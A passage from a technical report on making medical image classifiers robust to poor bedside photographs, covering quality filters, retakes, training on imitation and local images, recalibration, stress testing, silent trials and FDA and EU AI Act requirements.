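| Kian Ara and colleagues | Photographs of the retina | Trained on images without their black borders | AUC 0.929; no uncropped comparison |
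| Yamanaka and colleagues | Phone photographs of skin | Trained on uncropped images | AUC 0.825–0.860 for scores of 2 or more; no cropped comparison |

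## Other remedies: better capture, quality filters and more varied training

Even a perfectly placed crop cannot fix a blurred rash, a yellow tint or a face that is half out of the frame. Staff can deal with some of these faults by retaking the photograph or taking several, and developers can train the classifier to handle photographs that remain poor.

### Asking for another photograph

It is easiest to replace a bad photograph while the patient is still in front of the camera. A quality filter checks each photograph within seconds and prompts the user to retake it if the quality is too poor. Vodrahalli, Ko and colleagues (2022), in *Development and Clinical Evaluation of an AI Support Tool*, tested such a filter, TrueImage 2.0, for patients who send photographs to a dermatologist.

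Researchers developed the filter with 1,700 photographs from 650 patients, keeping about a fifth for testing. Dermatology residents graded each photograph from 0 (clear) to 4 (impossible to interpret), and a grade of 2 or worse counted as poor. The filter combines four neural networks with six simpler models that measure properties such as fine texture and very dark or bright areas. When it rejects a photograph, it outputs a reason, such as blur or bad lighting. On the test photographs, its AUC was 0.78 for poor quality overall, 0.84 for blur and 0.70 for bad lighting.

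In a pilot study, 98 patients at Stanford's skin clinics had up to four attempts to photograph their own skin with an iPhone 12. The abstract reports 68% fewer patients with a poor photograph, but the results section gives 56% for all 98 patients. The higher figure appears to cover only the 85 who took a photograph that the software accepted. The table separates the two groups, and some of its numbers are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

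| | Photograph accepted | Never accepted | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 85 | 13 | 98 |
| First photograph poor | 25 | 9 | 34 |
| Final photograph poor | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Average extra time | 20 seconds | 100 seconds | 30 seconds |

A fall from 34 poor photographs to 15 is a useful gain for half a minute's work. It may not all be due to the software, because there was no comparison group of patients who simply took a second picture. The software also accepted about eight photographs that the dermatologists considered poor, and it never accepted a photograph from 13 patients, four of whom had taken a good one at the first attempt.

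The pilot took place in well-lit clinics and enrolled only people who could photograph their own skin. In an emergency department, a nurse would hold the phone, which might make retakes quicker. But a blur warning doesn't help if the patient can't stop shivering.

A quality filter is a classifier, so it can also suffer from distribution shift. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore adjusted their filter's decision threshold by hand before the pilot, using pictures from the clinic. The filter's four networks process only a central square of 128 or 256 pixels, taken after the picture's longest side is shrunk to 512. In a photograph taken from the foot of a trolley, that square might contain mostly blanket, though some of the filter's simpler models cover the whole frame.

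### Checks for framing, skin texture and position

Other filters are designed to prevent faults before the photograph is taken, or to detect faults other than blur. *DermAI* (Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone application for skin clinics in Brazil. It shows on-screen guides for centring the lesion, instructs the user to shoot from about 5 cm away, and previews the square crop that the classifier will receive. A small network on the phone then checks for blur, bad exposure and compression damage, and the application prompts the user to retake the photograph if necessary. It saves both the crop and the original.

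The preview is a good idea for emergency care because it lets staff correct a bad crop immediately. The 5 cm distance suits a small mole but is too close for a face, and St Vincent's Hospital Melbourne recommends 30 to 45 cm. Bezerra and colleagues trained the quality check on artificially damaged images and give no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how many bad photographs the check catches.

*Beyond Blur* assesses a whole case instead of a single picture. A network marks where the fine lines of the skin are visible in up to three photographs: a close-up, an angled view and a distant view. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, then estimates whether a dermatologist could use the set. Visible skin lines raise the estimate in a close-up but lower it slightly in a distant view, where they suggest that someone submitted a second close-up by mistake. The network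 takes about 20 milliseconds per image on an iPhone 12 mini.

The AUC was 0.96 on 357 cases where three dermatologists agreed about usability, and 0.81 on 331 cases where they did not. The threshold was set to pass at least 90% of usable cases, because rejecting a usable case can deny someone care, while passing a poor one mainly wastes a doctor's time. Even with this lenient threshold, nearly a third of the rejections in each group were wrong. The filter rejected 73 of the disputed cases, 23 of which most of the dermatologists considered usable, and 56 of the agreed cases, 18 of which were usable.

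A lenient filter is harder to justify when the photographs go to a classifier. A dermatologist can ask for another photograph if the first is unusable, but most classifiers return a probability for any image. The filter passed half of the unusable disputed cases, so a hospital using it before a classifier would need to reset the threshold to account for the harm from wrong results.

Neither filter checks whether the patient is positioned correctly. In *Automated Detection of Positioning Errors in Bitewing Radiographs Using Deep Learning*, Rabelo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find three kinds of positioning error in dental X-rays that show the upper and lower back teeth in one image. They used 403 X-rays that students had taken of mannequins.

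| Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The beam partly missed the receptor, leaving a blank area | 96.3% |
| Neighbouring teeth overlap because the beam came from the wrong angle | 93.4% |
| The receptor was in the wrong place in the mouth | 73.2% |

The network for receptor placement would have raised a false alarm for about 40 of the 177 correctly placed receptors, and each false alarm means a second dose of radiation. Retaking a photograph is harmless by comparison, although it takes time and may mean moving an injured patient.

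The team's grading of blank areas is the most useful idea for photographs. A blank area counted as minimal if it missed the region of interest and critical if it hid so much that the image was useless. A similar check for faces could accept a head turned to the left if the rash is on the right cheek, and reject the same picture for a comparison of the two eyelids. But the study's networks confused the middle grade with the other two, and overall accuracy for severity was 79.3%. Even these results may be too favourable, because all the images came from three mannequins of the same model, so the networks were trained and tested on the same teeth. Rabelo and colleagues call for a study of real patients before anyone uses the system in a clinic.

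### What happens to rejected patients

The best-known example of the drawbacks of rejecting poor images is Google's early system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. The system was meant to give a result in minutes, whereas a specialist's report could take up to ten weeks. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. The developers had designed it to reject low-quality images so that its results would be accurate, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

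Patients whose images failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid leave. Nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures, and were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed a healthy eye. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), Google reported that the team had changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed each ungradable image with the patient's records before deciding whether to refer the patient.

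*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening retinopathy in 7,651 Thai patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. Specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The system referred 31.5% of patients because of eye disease, poor vision or ungradable images. The study excluded people who could not be photographed. A later US primary care programme also struggled to obtain usable images, according to MDedge, which quotes suggestions for better training and robotic cameras.

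Rejecting photographs can also make a classifier look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 patients come to an emergency department and 200 of them cannot pose. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Can pose | Cannot pose | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Classifier's accuracy | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Rejected by the filter | 40 | 140 | 180 |
| Severely ill | 40 | 80 | 120 |
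| Severely ill and rejected | 2 | 56 | 58 |

Without a filter, the classifier is right for 866 patients. With the filter, it gives results for 820 patients and is right for about 738 of them, so its reported accuracy rises from 0.87 to

738 ÷ 820 = 0.90

The filter does not improve any patient's result, and it leaves 18% of all patients and 48% of the severely ill without any result. It prevents 52 wrong results, which helps if a doctor promptly examines everyone it rejects. If staff treat "no result" as "nothing found", the filter does more harm than its reported accuracy would suggest.

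Published accuracy figures often exclude rejected images. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), a validation study in Thailand, analysed 25,326 gradable images. The Korean skin study likewise used only hand-selected photographs. Developers can avoid misleading readers by reporting the share of patients who received no result and how many of them were seriously ill.

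Whether rejected patients are sicker depends on why their photographs fail. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* found that 7.6% of people screened had ungradable images and no result from the alternative examination with a slit lamp, a microscope for the eye. This group was older than the rest, with a mean age of 72. Of 3,567 people whose images were ungradable at their first screening, 28.4% had ungradable images again at the next. If everyone had the same chance of failure at each screening, the figure would be closer to 8%. Some patients are persistently difficult to photograph, so asking them for another picture often won't help.

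Those people did not necessarily have worse disease. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, based on a US programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives, reports on 799 patients with ungradable images who later had a full eye examination. Sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common among them, although 24% had a diagnosis of retinopathy with no severity recorded. Many retinal photographs fail because of small pupils and clouded lenses, which both become more common with age. In an emergency department, severe illness can prevent a patient from posing for a photograph, so the link between image rejection and severity is probably stronger there.

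### Taking several photographs

A hospital can also keep imperfect photographs and combine the results from several of them. Hekler, Maron and colleagues (2023), in *Using Multiple Dermoscopic Photographs of One Lesion Improves Melanoma Classification*, tested this on 656 suspicious lesions at eight German hospitals. Dermatologists took six dermoscopic images of each lesion, varying the angle, the position and the type of light. A network trained on public images scored each picture, and the team averaged the scores.

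They compared this with using one image alone, and with using one image plus five copies that software had rotated, zoomed or brightened. Calibration error is the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy.

| Images for each lesion | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.905 | 0.131 |
| One plus five artificial copies | 0.929 | 0.086 |
| Six real photographs | 0.930 | 0.072 |

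For AUC, the artificial copies worked as well as the real photographs, whereas Young and colleagues found that averaging over transformed copies did not raise AUC. The real photographs had a clearer advantage in stability. Hekler and colleagues repeated each prediction three times with different pictures of the same lesion and measured the gap between the highest and lowest confidence. The gap averaged 0.149 with one photograph per prediction and 0.115 with two. Predictions made with artificial copies were less stable than those made with a single unaltered image.

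Artificial copies share their original's faults, while a new photograph from another angle may reveal part of a mole that a reflection had hidden. If the random variation between photographs were independent, averaging n of them would divide its typical size by √n. With two photographs that predicts

0.149 ÷ √2 ≈ 0.105

which is a little better than the 0.115 that the team measured. Averaging doesn't remove faults that all the photographs share, such as a yellow lamp or an oxygen mask.

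In an emergency, each extra picture takes a few seconds, but it also makes it more likely that one will be sharp. One very bad photograph can still distort the average score. If three pictures of a diseased patient score 0.60, 0.60 and 0.20, the average is 0.47, which gives a false negative at a threshold of 0.5. The median, 0.60, would correctly give a positive result in this case.

The dermatologists in the German study avoided skin markings and other known artefacts as far as possible, and the study excluded lesions near the eye. The pictures were also dermoscopic, so the gain could be larger or smaller with ordinary emergency photographs.

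### Training on imitation photographs

Augmentation prepares a classifier for poor pictures by altering its training images at random. Each time the training software uses an image x, it first applies a random change T, such as a rotation, a blur or a shift in colour, and keeps the label y. It then minimises the average cross-entropy loss,

−ln p(y | T(x))

over many random changes. A classifier that depends on fine texture will often be wrong on blurred copies, so training pushes it towards signs that survive blurring.

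Any change to a training image must leave its label correct. Rotating a picture of a mole does not affect the label, but strongly reddening pale skin could create what looks like a rash. The same problem arises in training quality filters, because darkening a good photograph can make it a poor one. *Beyond Blur* therefore avoided all changes of brightness and colour, while Vodrahalli and colleagues used small ones and found that they still improved the filter.

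How closely the changes imitate real faults seems to matter a great deal. In *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph*, Kuo, Tsai and colleagues (2021) studied X-rays photographed from a computer screen. They wrote software to add eight effects to an original X-ray file, including overexposure, motion blur, moiré and compression damage. They tuned the strength of the effects until the results resembled 175 real photographs, then trained a network on about 500,000 imitation photographs.

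The table gives the average AUC for six findings. "Fine-tuned" means the team took the network trained on original files and continued training it on 1,759 real photographs.

| Test photographs | Original files, original network | Photographs, original network | Photographs, fine-tuned | Photographs, trained on imitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital as the training data | 0.86 | 0.77 | Not tested | 0.84 |
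| Another hospital | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Another hospital, taken by nine residents | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

On photographs of X-rays from the original hospital, the imitations restored 0.07 of the 0.09 that the network had lost. A small loss probably remained at the other hospital too. Recovery there looks complete against an AUC of 0.75 on the original files, but the separate AUCs for the six findings on those files average 0.77. The new network was also more consistent when a physician photographed the same X-rays with ten combinations of phone and monitor, with an intraclass correlation of 0.85 to 0.93, compared with 0.39 to 0.77 for the original network.

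A scanning application had already aligned every photograph before the networks processed it, much as a cropping system would. The original network still lost 0.09 in AUC, which suggests that cropping would leave some of the problem uncorrected. Different training recovered most of the loss. The comparison with fine-tuning is less conclusive, because the imitation network trained on hundreds of times as many images.

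Copying the method in an emergency department would be harder. The developers would need the original training images, which a hospital that buys a finished classifier rarely has. To tune the effects, they would also need pairs of photographs of the same patient, for example one posed and one taken on a trolley. Software can imitate dim light or camera shake fairly easily, but it cannot show the far side of a turned face or readily predict how a swollen cheek will change shape when the patient lies down.

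### Adding local photographs

Real emergency photographs already include these changes. Developers can add local photographs to the original training set and retrain the classifier, or fine-tune the existing classifier on the local photographs alone. Fine-tuning takes less computation and requires the classifier's weights but not the original training set.

Bezerra and colleagues measured how local photographs affect skin classifiers by training several networks on PAD-UFES-20 (a public set of smartphone pictures of skin lesions), on photographs collected with their application, or on both. The "filtered" version of the public set leaves out pictures that failed the application's quality check. DDI is a small, difficult collection that none of these networks had trained on. The table shows average accuracy for six diagnoses.

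| Trained on | Tested on public set | Tested on DDI | Tested on local photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public set | 0.746 | 0.167 | 0.498 |
| Public set, filtered | 0.782 | 0.158 | 0.520 |
| Local photographs | 0.718 | 0.415 | 0.804 |
| Filtered public set and local photographs | 0.851 | 0.570 | 0.851 |

Filtering the public pictures raised accuracy on local photographs by 2 points, while training on local photographs raised it by 31. The 31-point gain is probably overstated, because the local collection has 3,401 images of only 200 lesions, about 17 per lesion, and the paper doesn't state that the team kept each lesion's images together when splitting the data. Koca and colleagues' airway study has the same weakness.

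The DDI column doesn't have this problem because its lesions came from elsewhere. Training on the local photographs still raised accuracy on DDI from 0.167 to 0.415, and training on the combined set raised it to 0.570. This is better evidence that more varied training helps, but the gain may not be due to photography, because the local photographs also had a different mix of patients and diseases.

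The bottom row suggests that developers should keep their old images when they add new ones. Networks trained only on local photographs did slightly worse on the public set, while those trained on the combined set did best on every test set. Kuo and colleagues found something similar with X-rays. A network trained from scratch on 1,759 photographs had an average AUC of 0.59 at the other hospital, compared with 0.71 for one first trained on the original files.

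Local training takes more time than any of the other remedies, but developers spend that time before the emergency, rather than staff during it. The Brazilian team had been collecting photographs for two years. An emergency department would need a confirmed diagnosis for each picture, along with consent and secure storage. It would also have to include the patients who are hardest to photograph. If staff collect only the clear pictures, the classifier will be trained on few difficult ones.

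### Adjusting the probabilities

Kuo and colleagues call their method recalibration, but the word more often means something much simpler. Ordinary recalibration leaves the classifier alone and adjusts its output. A common version, Platt scaling, converts a probability p into

p′ = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a·s + b))), where s = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Developers choose the two numbers a and b to fit a sample of local patients with known diagnoses. This takes far fewer photographs than retraining and adds no work for the doctor at the bedside.

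It works well if poor photographs shift everyone's score in the same way. In the earlier example of ten patients, every trolley photograph scored 30% lower than the posed one. Dividing the trolley scores by 0.7, an even simpler correction, restores all ten original scores and reduces the flip rate from 20% to zero. But for a patient who sat up and posed, the same correction would raise a score of 0.40 to 0.57 and produce a false positive. A department that sees both kinds of patient needs to record how each photograph was taken, or accept a compromise correction for both.

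Recalibration of this kind also cannot correct the order of the scores. If a blurred photograph of a sick patient scores 0.30 and a clear photograph of a healthy one scores 0.40, any adjustment that increases with the score still ranks the healthy patient higher. AUC depends only on that order, so Platt scaling with a positive a could not have recovered any of the AUC that the X-ray classifier lost. Retraining recovered most of it because the photographs still contained the necessary information. For findings that depend on very fine detail, such as small lung nodules, Kuo and colleagues advise against using photographs.

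## How developers test robustness before clinical use

Cropping, quality filters, retraining and recalibration can affect one another. A new cropper changes the images the classifier receives, for example, so the old decision threshold may no longer suit them. Developers therefore need to test the complete system in the form the hospital will use. A sensible programme starts with cheap tests on existing images and ends with live patients:

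1. State the capture conditions the system is meant to handle.
2. Change one condition at a time to find the range in which it still works.
3. Photograph the same patients in standard and emergency conditions.
4. Test the finished system on consecutive patients at another hospital.
5. Run it silently in the emergency department before staff see its output.

### Stating the capture conditions

Nobody can properly test a claim that a classifier "works on phone photographs", because it doesn't specify which photographs. The table gives an example of a more useful statement for the hypothetical eyelid classifier, using invented limits.

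| Condition | Intended range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Each eye at least 100 pixels wide in the original | Retake from closer |
| Out-of-plane turn | Up to 20° to either side | Retake, or give no result if the patient can't turn |
| In-plane tilt | Any | Not applicable, because the cropper levels the eyes |
| Covering | Both upper eyelids and pupils visible | Move the mask if that is safe, otherwise give no result |
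| Light | No hard shadow across either eye | Move the lamp and retake |
| Phone | Two named models | Test the new phone before using it |

A limit on the eye's size in pixels is better than a limit on the camera's distance in metres, because two phones at the same distance can record an eye at very different sizes. Staff or software must also be able to check each limit at the bedside.

Developers should write down the range of photographs the classifier is meant to handle before they test anything. Otherwise they can narrow the range afterwards until it excludes the failures. They should also estimate what share of patients the range covers, which they can do with about a hundred consecutive emergency photographs and no classifier. If 40% of patients fall outside the range, even an accurate classifier might not be much use.

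### Changing one condition at a time

In a graded sweep, developers fix the classifier's threshold using standard photographs, decide how large a drop in performance they could accept, and then make one condition steadily worse. Petrie and colleagues ran such a sweep on blurred and recoloured photographs of moles. These invented results are for a sweep of head turn.

| Head turn | Sensitivity | Loss |
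|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.91 | – |
| 10° | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 20° | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| 30° | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 45° | 0.68 | 0.23 |

If the largest acceptable loss is 0.05, the range ends at 20°. It should end at a smaller angle if the sample is too small to rule out a larger loss at 20°. Developers need volunteers who can turn their heads for this test, because software can't produce the turned views from a photograph taken straight on.

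Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) helped to establish the method, which they call progressive stress testing, in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*. They tested four kinds of network on chest X-rays and skin lesion images, applying six levels each of changes to contrast, brightness, sharpness, blur and gamma (which alters mid-tones more than the darkest and brightest tones).

AUC mostly stayed stable, but sensitivity and the false positive rate changed at a fixed threshold, as they did in the earlier trolley example. The size of the effect also varied by disease. Transformers, a newer network design, were less affected than convolutional networks. However, the transformer retrained without first learning from everyday photographs lost much of that advantage, so the design alone does not guarantee robustness.

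Performance doesn't always change steadily with severity, as it did for Islam and colleagues, and the edge of the acceptable range is harder to locate when it doesn't. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026) added five levels of simulated noise to CT slices from 52 patients at an outside source. One classifier had an AUC of 0.468 on the original slices, no better than guessing, and between 0.638 and 0.750 on the noisy ones. Noise can't have added information about the disease. The paper takes the result as a sign that the classifier was sensitive to the kind of image it received, and warns against treating it as a benefit of a lower radiation dose. A developer who saw accuracy rise as photographs got darker should similarly suspect a mismatch with the training images.

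Testing one condition at a time also misses the effects of combinations. Five conditions at five levels each make 3,125 combinations, far too many to photograph, so developers must choose a sample. The most useful sample would include each combination in proportion to how often it occurs in the emergency department.

### Counterfactual images

Dimming and blurring are crude imitations of a new camera or scanner. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) used a generative model to estimate how a patient's X-ray would have looked if a different machine had taken it. The model converts the original image into a compressed set of numbers, then builds a new image from those numbers and the label of a different scanner. Reusing the numbers is meant to preserve the patient's anatomy. The original diagnosis still applies to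 the new image, so developers can score the classifier without collecting new diagnoses.

The team compared the change in performance on generated images with the change on real images from the other scanner, which it had matched for how common each diagnosis was. For comparison, it also tried five simple image alterations, such as blurring and adjusting contrast. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predicted and real changes in performance rose and fell together perfectly.

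| What changed | Correlation, generated images | Correlation, best simple change | Right direction, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Patients' recorded sex, chest X-rays | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex together, chest X-rays | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Scanner, mammograms | 0.69 | Weaker | 96% |

This is a clear improvement on simple changes. Performance actually rose when classifiers moved to one of the two makes of X-ray machine, and the generated images predicted the rise while the simple changes did not. For the move to the other make, the average error of the prediction was 0.017, compared with 0.041 to 0.045 for the simple changes. (These errors are in average precision, a measure of how well the classifier ranks diseased images above healthy ones.)

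The 0.93 is less impressive than it looks, though. It comes from 18 classifiers in two groups of nine, and real performance fell in one group and rose in the other. A method could get a high correlation just by telling the groups apart, without knowing which of the nine classifiers in a group would cope best. Kendall's τ helps to check this, because it compares the classifiers two at a time:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

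Of the 153 possible pairs, 81 contain one classifier from each group. If the method put all of those in the right order and guessed the rest, τ would be about

81 ÷ 153 = 0.53

The published value is 0.49. So there is good evidence that generated images predicted whether a move would do harm, but almost none that they could be used to choose the most robust classifier for a given scanner. The evidence for using them to choose a classifier is slightly better when scanner and sex changed together, where τ was 0.83, compared with 0.77 for ordering the four groups perfectly and guessing the order within each.

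On mammograms, the method underestimated the losses. For the scanner where it underestimated them most, its average error in AUC was 0.031, hardly better than the 0.033 to 0.040 of the simple changes. The comparison also slightly favours the generated images, because Stammel and colleagues tried each simple change at only one strength.

An emergency department could not use the method straight away. The team trained its generator on images from both the original and target scanners, although it didn't need their diagnoses. An emergency department would need a large set of its photographs labelled with pose, light and phone. Collecting these is easier than confirming thousands of diagnoses, but a hospital that had them could also photograph some patients properly and skip the generator. The generator would also have to fill in anatomy hidden by a turned head, such as a cheek, which isn't necessary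 when only the scanner changes.

### Probabilistic robustness

Much robustness research looks for the worst case, meaning the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier fail. This matters if someone is trying to fool the system. A ceiling lamp isn't, so it is more useful to know how often ordinary disturbances cause errors. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, define this for an image x with correct label y as

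R(x) = probability that f(x + δ) = y

where f is the classifier and δ is a random disturbance no larger than a set limit. In practice, developers apply many random disturbances and count. If the classifier is right on 170 of 200 altered copies, R is about 0.85, with a standard error of 0.025.

Zhang and colleagues tested two networks on microscope images of bowel tissue in nine classes. The smaller network, ResNet-18, correctly classified 90.7% of undamaged images. Its robustness was 66.0% for defocus and 40.2% for motion blur. The larger network, ResNet-50, was more accurate on undamaged images but had nearly the same robustness for motion blur, at 40.7%. The standard images in this collection are only 28 pixels square, so blur may have been unusually damaging.

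The paper's definition of robustness is slightly ambiguous. The formula counts answers that match the correct label, but the paper also describes robustness as the chance that the prediction stays the same. A classifier that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0 by the formula and 1 by the description. Developers can avoid this ambiguity by separately reporting accuracy under disturbance and the flip rate, which is how often the prediction changes.

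R also depends on which disturbances the developers choose, and how often each one occurs. Suppose a classifier's robustness is 0.95 under mild blur, 0.75 under moderate blur and 0.40 under severe blur. If the test uses the three equally, the average is 0.70. If 80% of a department's photographs have mild blur, 15% moderate and 5% severe, the average is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.89

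The second figure is the relevant one, but the developers can calculate it only if someone has measured the blur in that department's photographs. An average can also hide patients for whom the classifier nearly always fails, so the spread of R across patients is worth publishing too.

None of these studies used ordinary clinical photographs. The counterfactual images were all radiographs, the probabilistic test used microscope slides, and the skin images in the progressive test came from a public archive of mostly dermoscopic pictures. The methods should also work on clinical photographs, but nobody has shown how well their results predict how much accuracy a classifier loses on photographs taken in non-standard conditions.

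### The same patients, cropped three ways

The third step needs real photographs. Staff photograph each patient twice, once as they find them and once in the standard pose. They take both photographs within a few minutes, before a rash fades or swelling goes down, and should vary the order where possible.

This is also the best opportunity to test cropping. Developers run one fixed classifier on three versions of the same emergency photographs: full frames, automatic crops, and crops drawn by an expert. They also run it on the standard photographs, prepared as the classifier normally requires. The classifier must stay fixed because retraining it for each version, as the heart ultrasound comparisons did, would not measure how cropping affects an existing classifier.

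An invented result for 400 patients could look like this.

| Photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.92 |
| Emergency, full frame | 0.74 |
| Emergency, automatic crop | 0.81 |
| Emergency, expert crop | 0.84 |

The emergency photographs cost 0.18 in accuracy, which divides into three parts:

0.92 − 0.74 = (0.81 − 0.74) + (0.84 − 0.81) + (0.92 − 0.84)

0.18 = 0.07 + 0.03 + 0.08

In this example, automatic cropping recovers 0.07 of the 0.18 lost. Detector error accounts for another 0.03, which a better detector might recover. Even perfect cropping would not recover the remaining 0.08, so developers would have to address light, blur, pose and training.

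More varied training might recover some of the 0.08 loss. The 0.03 also needs careful interpretation, because expert crops can do worse than automatic ones if the expert leaves a wider margin than the classifier was trained on. The expert should therefore follow the same rules for margin, shape and levelling as the detector.

Because every version shows the same patients, developers can count how many results each one changes. Going from full frames to automatic crops, suppose 48 patients change from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong. The net gain is 28 patients, or 0.07, and its standard error is

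√(48 + 20 − 28² ÷ 400) ÷ 400 ≈ 0.020

so the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.11. With two separate groups of 400 patients, it would run from about 0.01 to 0.13. The 20 patients whom cropping harmed also deserve a look. If most of them wore oxygen masks, the detector probably needs more training images with masks.

Patients who can't pose have no standard photograph for comparison. Developers can still include them in the three emergency versions, but should report their results separately, because the 0.92 comes only from patients well enough to sit up. It is also worth running the automatic cropper on the standard photographs, to check that it doesn't worsen results for patients whose photographs didn't need cropping.

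### Consecutive patients at another hospital

The paired test measures the effect of photography, but it is usually done at one hospital with staff who know about the study. The fourth step is external validation at a new hospital on consecutive patients, meaning everyone who meets the entry criteria, in the order they arrive. Staff there take the photographs as they normally would, and the developers don't adjust the threshold after seeing the results.

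Such a study needs enough patients with the disease. To estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the number of diseased patients is roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

For a sensitivity of 0.90 and a margin of 5 percentage points,

n = 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138.3

so the study needs about 139 diseased patients. If the sensitivity turns out to be nearer 0.80, it needs 246.

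Those numbers apply to each condition that the developers want to describe separately. If 10% of patients have the disease, finding 139 of them takes about 1,390 patients. If only a fifth of patients are lying flat, finding 139 diseased patients who are lying flat takes

139 ÷ (0.10 × 0.20) = 6,950

patients in all. Few hospitals could manage that quickly. Developers can pool several hospitals, or deliberately recruit more patients from the rarer condition, as long as they don't then treat the mixture as typical.

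Published studies are often far smaller. In the Korean emergency study's external test, the classifier correctly identified 15 of 16 cellulitis cases, a sensitivity of 0.94, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.70 to almost 1.

Extra photographs of the same patient don't solve the problem, because they tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between results for one patient is ρ, then m photographs are worth about

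m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With five photographs and a correlation of 0.8, that is only 1.2. When developers do have several images per patient, they should calculate confidence intervals by patient. The CT noise study did this by drawing whole patients at random 2,000 times and recalculating its results each time.

### Running the classifier silently

In a silent trial, often called shadow deployment, the classifier runs on live photographs but staff don't see its output. Patients get their usual care, and the developers later compare the stored predictions with the final diagnoses. This tests parts of the system that can't be tested with a collected set of images, such as whether photographs upload properly, how long a result takes, and what happens after a phone's software updates.

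The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper in August to collect comments on regulating generative AI devices (FDA, 2026). It lists shadow deployment among the ways to confirm that such a device works under realistic conditions, alongside options ranging from tests on past patient data to randomised trials (*Mondaq's A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The paper covers only generative devices and is explicitly not guidance.

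The final diagnoses in a silent trial can be wrong. If doctors order further tests only for patients they already suspect are ill, some missed cases will stay in the records as healthy, and a classifier's correct detection of one will be counted as a false positive. Following up a random sample of apparently healthy patients reduces this problem.

Quality filters complicate silent trials, in which the classifier's output is hidden from the treating doctors. If the filter's prompts to retake bad photographs are hidden too, nobody retakes them, and the trial tests a different system from the one the hospital will use. It makes more sense to show these prompts and hide only the diagnosis. The hospital also has to decide beforehand what to do if the hidden output suggests that a doctor has missed something dangerous. One option is for a clinician outside the treating team to review such cases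 the same day.

The trial also has to last long enough. A department that sees three diseased patients a week would need about 46 weeks to reach 139. However long it runs, a silent trial can't measure how staff respond to the output, including whether they follow wrong answers, so developers need a further study with the output switched on.

### What to report

Besides AUC and overall accuracy, a useful report should give at least:

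- sensitivity and specificity at a threshold fixed before the test, with confidence intervals
- the flip rate between standard and emergency photographs, with separate counts for positive to negative and negative to positive
- calibration in each condition
- all of these by pose and by phone model
- the number of patients who got no result, and how many of them had the disease

Developers need to count predictions that change from positive to negative separately from those that change from negative to positive, because the consequences differ. In the first case a sick patient may be sent home, while in the second a patient may get an unnecessary scan.

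Developers should also report sensitivity with and without the patients whose photographs the filter rejects. If the filter rejects the photographs of 15 of 150 diseased patients and the classifier detects disease in 122 of the other 135, sensitivity is 0.90 among patients with accepted photographs but 0.81 among all 150.

Developers should test the exact version they plan to release, because a robust result for one training run may not apply to the next. Networks that score the same on familiar images can fail differently on new ones, so Stammel and colleagues trained each of their networks three times from different random starts.

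### Legal duties and recommendations

US law requires companies to get FDA authorisation before selling most diagnostic classifiers, but the agency's guidance on what evidence to submit is not legally binding, even when final. *FDA's Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers testing and risk management over a device's whole life, but it is a draft marked as not for implementation. It includes an example of a model card, a short summary of a device, which would be a natural place to state the capture conditions. According to *Taylor's FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026), the agency made finalising the draft a priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

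*FDA's Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a related document that is already final, advises companies on how to get planned changes authorised in advance. A developer could use such a plan to cover retraining on local photographs, provided the plan describes the change and how the developer will test the result.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. It doesn't set a maximum loss of accuracy or mention photographs taken in non-standard conditions. EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, lists the Act as in force, but not all of its duties apply yet.

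The delay comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, to medical devices that need an outside assessment under EU device law (*Mondaq's Life Sciences Outlook 2026*). The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing device rules already give enough protection for parts of the AI Act not to apply.

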